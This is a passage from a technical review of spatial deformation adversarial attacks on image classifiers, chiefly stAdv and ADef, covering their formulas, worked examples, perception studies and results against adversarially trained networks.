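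stAdv minimises the sum

L_adv + λ · L_flow

with the weight λ set to 0.05 in the main experiments. At that weight, differences between neighbours that total 20 pixels cost as much as one logit. If λ is too large, the search may settle for a smooth deformation that doesn't fool the classifier, and if it is too small, the picture may visibly buckle. For a further set of examples, Xiao and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 to find deformations that fooled the network with as little distortion as possible.

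stAdv uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization method that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 for their additive attack. In each round, stAdv deforms the picture and computes both terms and their gradients. L-BFGS uses the gradients from recent rounds to estimate how the slope is changing, which usually gives a better direction than the latest gradient alone. It then tries a step in that direction and shortens it until the sum falls. stAdv does not need PGD's projection step, because it sets no fixed limit on the deformation.

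### Success rates without a budget

On networks trained in the ordinary way, stAdv almost always succeeded in 2018:

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy on clean pictures | stAdv's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | MNIST | 98.58% | 99.95% |
| Model B | MNIST | 98.94% | 99.98% |
| Model C | MNIST | 99.11% | 100.00% |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 93.16% | 99.56% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 95.82% | 98.84% |

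The wide ResNet-34 has almost a hundred times as many weights as the ResNet-32, but its size offered little protection. Xiao and colleagues showed deformed ImageNet photographs but gave no success rate for them. Later researchers measured success rates on ImageNet when they compared stAdv with their own attacks. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) measured 98.8% on one network. In *SSTA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured 100% on five networks, two of them vision transformers, a newer design than the networks in the table.

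These percentages mean something different from PGD's. A PGD success rate at ε = 8/255 is the share of pictures that the attack can cause the classifier to mislabel without changing any pixel value by more than 8/255. stAdv's rate has no fixed limit on the deformation, so the attack can bend a picture further when a smaller deformation fails. Two laboratories can therefore both report 100% with deformations of very different sizes.

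Xiao and colleagues reported a root-mean-square displacement, an average that gives extra weight to large movements, of 0.052 for MNIST, 0.0028 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0002 for ImageNet-like photographs. They gave no unit. It is very unlikely to be the pixel, because moving a photograph by 0.0002 of a pixel would change its brightness by less than an ordinary image file can record. If the figures are fractions of the image's width, they equal about 1.5, 0.09 and 0.06 pixels.

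Other researchers have since put a hard limit on how far the attack can move a lookup point. In the experiments in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, the limit was 1.6 pixels along each axis.

### Where the pixels move

stAdv turned one MNIST "0" into a "2" mainly by moving pixels along the outline of the digit, in places in opposite directions. In a CIFAR-10 picture of an aeroplane, the largest displacements lay near the edges of the plane. Xiao and colleagues also deformed a photograph of a mountain bike so that the network labelled it a goldfish, a Maltese dog or a tabby cat. Other objects were in view, but nearly 90% of the movement fell on the bike. The direction of the movement varied with the target label, while its location stayed much the same.

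stAdv would move pixels mostly at edges with almost any classifier, because the effect of a displacement is proportional to the slope of the brightness, which is steep only at edges and in texture. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* concludes from this pattern that edges matter for misleading classifiers. That fits the fact that networks detect edges in their early layers, but the pattern is weak evidence for it. The concentration of movement on the bike is better evidence about the network, because the other objects in the photograph have edges too.

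Additive attacks can also change the plain areas that deformations leave unchanged. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* proves that combining the two kinds of attack can produce images that neither can produce alone, if the original has areas of both high and low contrast.

### What viewers notice

The claim that stAdv's pictures look natural rests on a study in which Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online participants pairs of pictures, using 600 photographs from an ImageNet-like set. Participants saw each pair for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic picture. They chose the deformed one in 47.01% ± 1.96% of trials. Each participant judged at most 50 pairs, and each pair received about five judgements, for a total of 2,740.

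The result is three points below 50%, which is more than the stated margin, so participants probably slightly preferred the originals, though the paper calls the deformed pictures almost indistinguishable from natural ones. The photographs also came from the set for which the researchers had searched for the gentlest deformation that worked. Above all, participants never saw pictures attacked with FGSM or the Carlini-Wagner method, so the study can't show that deformations look more natural than added noise. The paper's only evidence for that is sample pictures shown side by side.

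Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, put both kinds of attack to one test. Participants saw the original and the attacked photograph one after the other, for a second each, and said whether they were the same. Each attack had three fixed budgets, with about 1,000 judgements for each. The table gives the share of pairs that participants called different:

| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
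|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, L∞ norm | 7% (2/255) | 11% (4/255) | 39% (8/255) |
| Additive, L2 norm | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| stAdv | 8% | 17% | 37% |

Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different. The three budgets in a column are meant to be about equally noticeable, so the table can't be used to rank the attacks. It does show that people notice large enough deformations as readily as noise. Laidlaw and colleagues tested five established attacks, each on networks trained to resist it. They found that L2 attacks, not stAdv, fooled the most pictures for a given visibility.

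Viewers notice more of the distortion when they have more time. Aydin and colleagues tested just ten photographs, set no time limit, and asked whether the second picture was the same as the first or slightly distorted. Participants judged 87.01% of identical pairs to be the same, but 50.51% of pairs with a stAdv picture. Liu and colleagues allowed 100 seconds per picture and let viewers zoom in, and their participants picked out more than 90% of the stAdv pictures.

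Longer viewing is probably not the only reason for the gap between those two results. Both groups also measured LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal responses to two pictures. For stAdv on ImageNet-like photographs, Aydin and colleagues report 0.021 and Liu and colleagues 0.1595. Some of that difference may come from how each group computed the distance, but a factor of more than seven suggests Liu and colleagues were showing much stronger deformations. Both groups were also promoting a rival attack, and without a budget they did not have to use the smallest deformations stAdv could find.

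### Later attacks built on flow fields

The rival attack from Aydin and colleagues splits a picture into one channel for brightness and two for colour, and applies the flow field only to the colour channels. Human eyes are less sensitive to displaced colour than to displaced brightness. The attack needs no smoothness penalty. It fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 98.1% of pictures, or 88.8% when displacements were limited to one pixel, and viewers judged 77.53% of its pictures to be the same as the original. It can't change a grey picture, and the researchers left out images with little colour.

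Liu and colleagues deform only the most eye-catching object, which a separate network finds. If the attack fails, they enlarge the region. Instead of using the smoothness penalty, they limit the flow field, starting with a small limit and raising it during the search. Their attack succeeded at least 99.86% of the time on all five networks, and participants judged 88.98% of the pictures to be unmodified.

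Both attacks need the classifier's gradients, but *STBA* (Liu, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a deformation attack that works without them. It tries a batch of random flow fields, submits the deformed pictures to the classifier, and estimates from the returned scores which way to adjust the flow. To keep the changes subtle, it deforms only the fine detail, which it isolates by subtracting a blurred copy of the picture. With at most 1,000 queries per picture, the attack succeeded nearly every time on most of the normally trained networks tested.

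Attacks from 2026 tend to describe the deformation with far fewer numbers. The radar attack in *SRAW-Attack* moves nine control points and computes the displacement of every other pixel with a smooth curve formula, so the deformation is smooth by construction. The attack updates the points much as PGD does, with a projection after each step, and allows the background to move further than the vehicle in the middle. Across eight networks, it succeeded on 78.62% of images on average, compared with 72.95% for PGD.

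Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, imitate wrinkles in paper or cloth. They add up ripples of three sizes around random centres and displace each pixel in proportion to the slope of the resulting surface. To find settings that fool the model, they use a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates. It uses no gradients and makes at most 350 trials per picture. They tested the attack on 300 photographs and four versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Accuracy fell from 93–98% to 42–66%. The deformed pictures also lowered the share of correct answers from six vision-language models by 23 to 31 percentage points.

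Deformation causes only part of that damage. The attack also multiplies each pixel's brightness by a factor between 0.4 and 1.2. This darkens most of the picture, though Hu and colleagues call the adjustment mild, and they do not report results for the wrinkles alone. When they asked GPT-4o to rate how natural the pictures looked, the originals scored 3.65 and the strongest attacks scored between 2.29 and 2.72.

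stAdv itself is still in use. Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, have language models tune it together with two additive attacks, to get fake pictures past deepfake detectors. They clip the output of all three to an L∞ budget before blending them, with 8/255 as the common budget in their comparison. This budget limits how much stAdv may change each pixel value, not how far it may move a pixel. Wherever a displaced edge would change a pixel by more than the budget allows, clipping cuts the change short, and what remains is a faint outline added to the original picture.

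## How ADef builds a deformation step by step

ADef searches for a flow field τ, as stAdv does, but computes each step with a short formula instead of a general-purpose optimiser. The formula gives the smallest deformation that would make a wrong label's logit equal to the correct label's if the logits changed linearly with the displacements. Alaifari and colleagues took the idea from an additive attack called DeepFool.

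### DeepFool: the shortest way to a tie

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and look for the most damage. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked instead for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, usually measured by its L2 norm. For a wrong label k and the correct label l, let

f(x) = logit of k − logit of l

f is negative while the correct label leads, and zero on the decision boundary, where the two labels tie. If f is linear with gradient w, the boundary is flat and the shortest way to it runs at a right angle:

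r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared entries of w. The step has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖, so a small perturbation is enough when the correct label has only a small lead, or when f changes steeply.

A network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool steps to where the boundary would be if f were linear, recomputes the gradient there, and repeats. Suppose the attacker can change only one pixel, by r, and f = −1 + 3r − r². The slope at the start is 3, so the first step goes to r = 0.333, where f is still −0.111. The slope there is 2.33, and the second step reaches r = 0.381, where f is −0.002. Further steps would approach the boundary at 0.382 without crossing it. DeepFool therefore multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02, which gives r = 0.389 and f = 0.015, so the wrong label now has the higher score. With a single variable, this is Newton's method for finding where a function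 equals zero, plus a small overshoot.

When there are several wrong labels, DeepFool estimates the distance to each one's boundary and steps towards the nearest, which may not belong to the runner-up. For example, a label that trails by 2 logits is 0.2 away if the gradient has length 10, while a label that trails by only 1 is 0.5 away if the gradient has length 2. DeepFool repeats this choice at every step using only the current estimated distances, so it may miss the smallest perturbation overall.

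Under the L∞ norm, the same reasoning gives

r = |f(x)| · sign(w) / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

This changes every pixel value by the same amount, as FGSM does, but the amount is just large enough to reach the linearised boundary.

In experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, DeepFool usually took fewer than three steps. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the L2 norm of its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the picture's, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. That comparison favours DeepFool, because FGSM suits an L∞ budget and had to use one ε for all pictures, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. DeepFool's perturbations were about a third to a half the size of FGSM's when measured by the L∞ norm on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

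The DeepFool paper also retrained its networks for five passes on images perturbed by DeepFool. This raised the average perturbation that DeepFool needed by about 50% on MNIST. Retraining on FGSM images sometimes lowered it, which the paper attributes to FGSM's perturbations being too large. Consistent with this, retraining on DeepFool perturbations enlarged two or three times also gave less robust networks. However, the paper measured these gains only with DeepFool, and stronger attacks might have shown smaller ones.

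*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) later refined the method by adding random restarts and a short final search near the boundary. The resulting attack, FAB, is the part of AutoAttack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation.

### From pixel changes to displacements

ADef keeps f but lets the attacker control the flow field instead of the pixel values. Define

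g(τ) = f(x∘(id + τ))

which is the value of f after the attacker deforms the picture by τ. Without any deformation, g(0) = f(x), which is negative. The attacker wants a small τ for which g(τ) is at least zero. For small displacements,

g(τ) ≈ f(x) + sum over all pixels of d(s, t) · τ(s, t)

where d(s, t) is the derivative of g with respect to the displacement of the pixel at column s and row t. It has a horizontal and a vertical part, and the dot means multiplying matching parts and adding the results. By the chain rule,

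d(s, t) = ∇f(s, t) · ∇x(s, t)

This is the classifier gradient, here ∇f(s, t), times the image gradient ∇x(s, t), which is the slope of the brightness in the two directions. stAdv uses the same kind of product to guide its deformation.

Setting the approximation to zero leaves a single equation:

sum over all pixels of d(s, t) · τ(s, t) = −f(x)

With two unknowns for every pixel, infinitely many flow fields solve it. ADef takes the least-squares solution, which has the smallest sum of squared displacements:

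τ(s, t) = −f(x) · d(s, t) / D

where D is the sum of |d(s, t)|² over all pixels. This is DeepFool's formula with d in place of w.

Suppose that f(x) = −1 and that only one pixel affects the result. The classifier gradient there is 10, and brightness rises by 0.3 per pixel to the right and by 0.4 per pixel downwards. Then d = (3, 4), D = 9 + 16 = 25, and

τ = −(−1) · (3, 4) / 25 = (0.12, 0.16)

The lookup point moves by 0.2 pixels. Brightness rises by 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.1, so f rises by 10 × 0.1 = 1, from −1 to 0, and the labels tie. If a hundred pixels had derivatives of this length, each lookup point would need to move only 0.002 pixels, because small displacements add up across a picture just as small changes to pixel values do in FGSM.

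The least-squares solution moves each pixel in proportion to the length of d, so pixels with little influence barely move. It does not minimise the T-norm, which Alaifari and colleagues use to measure the result. To minimise the largest displacement, ADef would have to move every pixel with a non-zero derivative by the same distance, much as FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount.

### Smoothing the field without missing the boundary

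The derivative d can change abruptly between neighbouring pixels, so a flow field that followed it would scramble fine detail. ADef therefore smooths the flow field with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each displacement with a weighted average of those around it. The weights follow a bell curve whose width is the standard deviation σ.

Simply averaging the finished field would spoil the solution, because the sum of d · τ would no longer equal −f(x). ADef avoids this by looking for a rough field ρ whose smoothed version Sρ solves the equation, where S stands for smoothing. In a Gaussian filter, pixel A counts for as much in pixel B's average as B does in A's. Mathematicians call such a filter self-adjoint, and it can move from one factor to the other without changing the sum:

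sum of d · Sρ = sum of Sd · ρ

With α = Sd, the equation becomes: sum of α · ρ = −f(x). Its least-squares solution is −f(x) · α divided by the sum of |α|². Smoothing that solution gives the flow field

τ = −f(x) · Sα / (sum of |α|²)

ADef thus smooths the derivative twice and divides by a number that makes up for the smoothing, so the equation still holds exactly.

A row of six pixels shows the effect. Let f(x) = −1, allow only horizontal movement, and use the weights ¼, ½ and ¼ in place of a full Gaussian filter:

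| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative d | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Displacement without smoothing | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Displacement with smoothing | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.1875 | −0.0625 |

Both fields solve the equation, since 4 × 0.125 + (−4) × (−0.125) = 1. Smoothing also moves the neighbouring pixels, and it increases the largest displacement from 0.125 to 0.1875 because the two derivatives have opposite signs and partly cancel when averaged. A wider filter cancels more of them, so it usually requires larger displacements.

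### Choosing a label, repeating and overshooting

One round of ADef runs as follows:

1. Take as candidates the wrong labels whose logits are closest to that of the correct label.
2. Compute a smoothed flow field for each candidate and keep the one with the smallest T-norm.
3. Deform the picture with that field. Stop if the classifier now returns a wrong label, and otherwise start the next round from the deformed picture.

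For a targeted attack, the attacker allows only one candidate label. In their untargeted attacks on MNIST, Alaifari and colleagues made all nine wrong labels candidates. On ImageNet they used only the second most likely label, which requires far fewer gradients but can miss a nearer boundary. The *Gradient-based attacks* documentation for Foolbox, an open-source attack library, describes a version of ADef that by default considers the 10 most likely classes and runs for at most 100 rounds.

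The total deformation is approximately the sum of the flow fields from all rounds, which Alaifari and colleagues write as τ*. The sum is not exact, because each new round looks up colours in a picture that earlier rounds have already deformed. If the attack ends on the boundary, ADef enlarges the total field and applies it once to the original picture:

y = x∘(id + (1 + η)τ*)

The overshoot η was 0.2 on MNIST and 0.1 on ImageNet, compared with DeepFool's 0.02. Applying the total field once avoids the blur that would build up if the image were interpolated in every round. The deformed image never needs clipping, because each new pixel is a weighted average of existing ones and so stays between 0 and 1. DeepFool's perturbations can push pixel values outside that range.

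ADef can work without access to the network's weights. In the thesis behind it, *Adversarial perturbations and deformations for convolutional neural networks* (2017), Gauksson estimated the derivatives numerically from the classifier's outputs, to imitate an attacker who can only send it pictures. This takes many queries, but searching over fewer dimensions reduced the number considerably.

### A small deformation is an addition at the edges

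When displacements are small, the deformed picture differs from the original at each pixel by approximately

∇x(s, t) · τ(s, t)

To first order, then, a deformation is an added perturbation that acts on edges and vanishes on flat areas.

Substituting ADef's step into this expression shows how closely it resembles DeepFool. For a grey picture without smoothing, the two attacks change the brightness of a pixel by

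| Attack | Change in brightness at a pixel |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | −f(x) · ∇f / ‖w‖² |
| ADef | −f(x) · ∇f · \|∇x\|² / D |

For the same target label, both attacks brighten the same pixels and darken the same pixels, apart from those that ADef can't change. ADef multiplies each change by the squared slope of the image at that pixel. If f is equally sensitive to two pixels, one on an edge with slope 0.5 changes 100 times as much as one in faint texture with slope 0.05. An unsmoothed ADef step on a greyscale image is therefore an additive attack with an unusual measure of size, which counts the same change as smaller at an edge than in faint texture and allows no change where the image is flat. Smoothing weakens the resemblance, because it may move a pixel in an unhelpful direction along with its neighbours. Colour also weakens it, because a single displacement changes all three colour values.

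ADef builds a "non-linear" perturbation from a series of linear steps. Each step treats the change in brightness as proportional to displacement, and the next step corrects the error. The error becomes large when a displacement exceeds the width of an edge. Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 1 over two pixels. The slope is 0.5, so the formula predicts a change of 1.5 for a three-pixel move, although brightness can't change by more than 1.

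### Success on undefended networks

Alaifari and colleagues tested ADef in 2018 on two MNIST networks and two ImageNet networks, all trained in the ordinary way. They attacked only the images that a network had classified correctly:

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | ADef's success rate | Mean T-norm (pixels) | Mean L∞ change | Mean number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 98.99% | 99.85% | 1.20 | 0.75 | 7.0 |
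| MNIST-B | 98.91% | 99.51% | 1.08 | 0.77 | 4.4 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 77.56% | 98.94% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 76.97% | 99.78% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 4.2 |

The averages cover successful attacks only. The researchers applied the three-pixel limit on the T-norm only after ADef had finished its search, so an attack could count as a failure because ADef found a larger deformation field than necessary.

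Three pixels are about 1% of the width of Inception-v3's 299-pixel photographs, but more than a tenth of the width of an MNIST image. Most of the deformations were well below this three-pixel limit on both datasets. The largest displacement averaged about 4% of the image width on MNIST and 0.2% on ImageNet. Alaifari and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are much more vulnerable to deformations than MNIST networks.

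Part of that difference probably comes from the labels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, and ADef aimed for the second most likely one. *Adversarial deformations for DNNs* (Alberti, 2019), a set of slides by one of ADef's inventors, shows a photograph of a ptarmigan that the network labels a partridge after a deformation that changes no pixel value by more than 0.027. Getting an unrelated label takes a larger deformation. In the same slides, the network labels a fig a "grocery store" after a deformation of 0.90 pixels, but a "gazelle" only after one of 2.60 pixels. Success rates near 99% therefore apply to an attacker who will accept any wrong label, and a targeted attack would probably exceed the three-pixel limit more often.

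### The price of smoothness

Alaifari and colleagues repeated the attack on Inception-v3 with filters of different widths:

| Standard deviation σ | Success rate | Mean T-norm | Mean L∞ change | Mean number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.12% | 0.53 | 0.16 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 | 0.26 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 | 0.31 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 | 0.37 | 5.5 |

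A little smoothing barely lowers the attack's success rate, but at σ = 8 nearly a third of the attacks fail. The mean T-norm more than doubles over the same range, and this understates the growth because the mean excludes every deformation larger than three pixels.

Some of these failures result from the limit on displacement rather than from the search. At σ = 8, for example, a deformed photograph of a recreational vehicle counted as a failure only because its flow field was too large. Alaifari and colleagues note that a three-pixel limit may be too strict for smooth fields. When a whole region moves together, a shift of four pixels can be harder to notice than neighbouring pixels moving half a pixel in opposite directions. The T-norm measures only the largest displacement, so unlike stAdv's smoothness penalty, it can't distinguish smooth movement from uneven movement.

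### Digits that begin to look like the target

Some of the deformed MNIST digits took on features of the wrong class. In one example, ADef curved the top of a 4 slightly, making it look more like a 9. In another, the network had misclassified an ordinary digit, and ADef's deformation changed the prediction to the correct label.

The distances follow the same pattern in a targeted test, where Alaifari and colleagues deformed one 9 towards each of the other digits. The deformation had a T-norm of 0.57 for a 4, 1.15 for a 7, 2.37 for a 0 and 2.53 for a 1. A 9 with a slightly open top resembles a 4, so these distances partly agree with how similar the digits look to a person.

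This makes the MNIST success rates harder to interpret. If a 4 bends far enough to be ambiguous, the new label is not clearly a mistake. Alaifari and colleagues did not ask people to read the deformed digits, so the share of such cases is unknown. This is less of a concern on ImageNet, because a movement of half a pixel can't turn one object's shape into another's.

Deformation attacks don't always change shapes smoothly. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that stAdv's flow fields tend to swap pixels within small regions, whatever the weight on the smoothness penalty. ADef can do the same without smoothing, because the derivatives at neighbouring pixels may point in opposite directions.

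### The four attacks side by side

The table compares the basic form of each attack. The visible traces are typical, and their strength depends on the budget and the image size.

| Attack | Variable optimised | Budget | Optimiser | Number of steps | Typical visible trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Pixel changes δ | L∞ norm of at most ε | One step along the signs of the input gradient | 1 | Fine grain over the whole picture, clearest on smooth areas |
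| PGD | Pixel changes δ | L∞ norm of at most ε | Repeated signed steps from a random start, each followed by projection | 7 to 100 in the tests by Mądry and colleagues | Grain like FGSM's, but less uniform in strength |
| stAdv | Flow field τ | No fixed limit; a smoothness penalty, usually with weight 0.05 | L-BFGS with a line search | Not fixed | Little noise; shifted edges and sometimes jumbled pixels in small regions |
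| ADef | Flow field τ | No limit during the search; T-norm of at most 3 to count as a success | Least-squares steps to the linearised boundary, with Gaussian smoothing | 4 to 7 on average | Slightly shifted edges; on digits, bent strokes that may resemble the target class |

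## Experiments that train against one kind and attack with the other

Two papers from 2018 tested deformations on networks trained against additive attacks, and their results appear to conflict. Xiao and colleagues found that such training leaves a network vulnerable to stAdv. Alaifari and colleagues found that it protects a network against ADef better than training on ADef does. Later experiments on larger networks explain part of the difference.

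### stAdv against additively trained networks

Xiao and colleagues used three MNIST networks and two CIFAR-10 networks, and trained each in three ways: on FGSM examples, on PGD examples, and by ensemble adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures computed on other networks. The L∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They then ran FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack within the same budgets, and stAdv with no limit on displacement. The table gives the attack success rates:

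| Network | Training | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (MNIST) | FGSM | 4.3% | 4.6% | 32.62% |
| | Ensemble | 1.6% | 4.2% | 48.07% |
| | PGD | 4.4% | 2.96% | 48.38% |
| Model B (MNIST) | FGSM | 6.0% | 4.5% | 50.17% |
| | Ensemble | 2.7% | 3.18% | 46.14% |
| | PGD | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.82% |
| Model C (MNIST) | FGSM | 3.22% | 0.86% | 30.44% |
| | Ensemble | 1.45% | 0.98% | 28.82% |
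| | PGD | 2.1% | 0.98% | 28.13% |
| ResNet-32 (CIFAR-10) | FGSM | 13.10% | 11.9% | 43.36% |
| | Ensemble | 10.00% | 10.3% | 36.89% |
| | PGD | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.19% |
| Wide ResNet-34 (CIFAR-10) | FGSM | 5.04% | 7.61% | 31.66% |
| | Ensemble | 4.65% | 8.43% | 29.56% |
| | PGD | 14.9% | 13.90% | 31.6% |

stAdv succeeded on 28.13% to 50.17% of images and the two additive attacks on 0.86% to 22.8%. stAdv was the most successful attack in every row. The paper's text puts the contrast more sharply than its table does, with additive attacks always below 10% and stAdv always above 30%. In fact the additive attacks reached 10% or more on four of the six trained CIFAR-10 networks, and stAdv stayed below 30% in three rows.

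Additive training does give partial protection against stAdv, though clearly less than against the attacks it was designed for. stAdv succeeded on at least 98.84% of images when these networks had no defence, so all three kinds of training cut its success rate by about half or more.

It is unclear how strong the attacks in this table were. Xiao and colleagues call the setting white-box, but they do not make clear whether they computed the attacked pictures on the defended networks or on the undefended ones. The FGSM column suggests they used the undefended ones. Mądry and colleagues, whose public code supplied the wide ResNet-34, found that their PGD-trained network misclassified 43.9% of pictures under untargeted FGSM at 8/255, compared with 14.9% in this table. Targeted attacks succeed less often, which may account for some of the gap.

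In a separate demonstration, the stAdv paper did reuse pictures in this way. Three attacks had each altered a photograph of a cinema so that an ordinary ImageNet network labelled it "missile". An adversarially trained network then labelled the FGSM and Carlini-Wagner versions "cinema", but still labelled the stAdv version "missile". If the figures in the table also come from reused pictures, an attacker working directly on the trained networks would succeed more often than the 28% to 50% shown there.

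### ADef and the reverse experiment

Alaifari and colleagues trained two MNIST networks on PGD examples and fresh copies of both on ADef examples, then attacked all four networks with PGD and ADef. PGD took 40 steps of size 0.01 within an L∞ limit of 0.3. ADef used the same settings as on the undefended networks, including a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of half a pixel.

| Trained on | Network | ADef's success rate | PGD's success rate | Accuracy on clean digits |
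|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | MNIST-A | 6.67% | 5.81% | 98.36% |
| PGD | MNIST-B | 20.35% | 5.84% | 98.74% |
| ADef | MNIST-A | 54.16% | 100.00% | 98.95% |
| ADef | MNIST-B | 45.07% | 100.00% | 98.79% |

Without any defence, ADef succeeded on more than 99% of digits. Training on PGD examples blocked most of ADef's deformations, while training on ADef examples blocked only about half of them and gave no measurable protection against PGD.

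Alaifari and colleagues called the result remarkable but wanted similar tests on ImageNet before drawing a firm conclusion. They judged from the distribution of deformation sizes that only the PGD-trained MNIST-A was truly robust to ADef.

### Why the two papers seem to disagree

The two sets of results can be compared most directly on ADef's MNIST-B and stAdv's model C, which appear to have the same architecture: two layers of 128 and 64 small filters, a layer of 128 units, and an output layer, with the same share of units switched off at random during training. Both papers credit the design to Florian Tramèr and colleagues.

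| | stAdv on model C | ADef on MNIST-B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with no defence | 100.00% | 99.51% |
| Success rate after PGD training | 28.13% | 20.35% |
| Goal | One chosen wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Limit on displacement | None | T-norm of at most 3 |
| How the attack keeps the flow smooth | Smoothness penalty | Gaussian filter |
| Optimiser | L-BFGS on the whole flow field | Repeated least-squares steps |

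On this network, PGD training stopped roughly three-quarters of the deformations in both papers' experiments. One result looks like a "poor defence" and the other like a "good defence" mainly because the papers used different comparisons. Xiao and colleagues compared the deformations' 28% success rate with the 1% to 2% that additive attacks achieved, while Alaifari and colleagues compared a 20% success rate with the 45% that remained after ADef training.

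The remaining gap of about eight points has several possible causes. stAdv had to reach a particular wrong label, which should lower its success rate, but it had no limit on how far it could move pixels. Its displacements on MNIST varied widely from digit to digit. If the paper gives them as fractions of the image's width, the root-mean-square displacement was about 3 pixels for a digit one standard deviation above the average, and the largest single displacement was larger still. Many such cases would have counted as failures for ADef.

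The optimisers differ too. Adversarial training reduces the network's sensitivity to small changes, so ADef's linear steps become longer and less accurate. ADef may then produce a larger deformation than necessary and exceed its limit. stAdv balances its loss against smoothness throughout the search and can revise earlier displacements. Neither paper ran both attacks on the same trained network, so these figures don't show how much each difference matters.

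A gap in stAdv accuracy between networks trained against L∞ attacks could be due entirely to chance. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) report two L∞ training runs of the same CIFAR-10 architecture. The two networks had almost identical accuracy under L∞ attacks (50.98% and 51.44%), but their accuracy under stAdv was 6.34% and 14.87%. Additive training does not control how a network responds to deformations, so networks with similar L∞ accuracy can differ by eight points or more under a deformation attack.

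The stAdv experiments include no result comparable to ADef's 6.67% on MNIST-A. MNIST-A follows a design from Mądry and colleagues, while all three MNIST networks in the stAdv experiments come from Tramèr and colleagues.

### How much displacement fits inside an additive budget

Because a small displacement changes brightness by roughly the slope times the distance, dividing an L∞ budget by the slope gives the largest displacement that stays within it:

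| Place in the image | Slope per pixel | L∞ budget | Displacement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, edge from 0 to 1 within one pixel | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 pixels |
| MNIST, edge from 0 to 1 over two pixels | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 pixels |
| Photograph, strong edge | 0.5 | 8/255 | 0.06 pixels |
| Photograph, faint texture | 0.05 | 8/255 | 0.63 pixels |

The first row is exact for movement along one axis. Bilinear interpolation over 0.3 pixels mixes in 30% of the neighbouring value, which can change a brightness between 0 and 1 by at most 0.3. A network that withstood every additive change up to 0.3 would therefore also withstand every horizontal deformation of any digit up to 0.3 pixels.

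ADef needed 1.08 to 1.20 pixels on average to fool the undefended MNIST networks. The additive budget covers between a quarter and about half of that distance. This makes it less surprising that PGD training helps on MNIST, because the training includes pixel changes like those small deformations cause, and the network only has to remain stable for about another half a pixel to a pixel.

ADef needed deformations of just under 0.6 pixels to fool the undefended ImageNet networks. At a strong edge, a budget of 8/255 covers about a tenth of that distance. The faint texture in the last row hardly matters, because ADef moves pixels mainly at edges. By this estimate, success on MNIST is a poor guide to results on photographs. But the estimate only covers which deformations lie inside the training budget, and a network can learn to ignore changes well outside it.

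### Rotations and shifts

A rotation-translation attack has only three parameters, so Engstrom and colleagues could search a grid of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 combinations per picture. They compared this search with a 200-step gradient attack and with an attack that tried ten random combinations and kept the one that was worst for the classifier.

The gradient attack was much weaker than the grid. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 62.69% under the gradient attack, 20.13% under the best of ten random tries and 2.80% under the grid. A tester who relied on gradients would have overestimated the network's robustness by about 60 points.

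The cause is the shape of the loss. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many separate peaks, most of them low. The loss is therefore non-concave, and an attack that climbs from a random start usually stops at a nearby low peak. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction to climb. PGD avoids this difficulty with additive perturbations because the peaks it reaches from different starting points have nearly the same height.

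The grid also gave a clear answer about additive training:

| Network | Clean | Shifts only, grid | Rotations only, grid | Both, grid | Both, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% | 79.84% |
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 98.65% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% | 81.23% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% | 62.69% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 80.21% | 59.02% | 20.98% | 6.02% | 33.24% |

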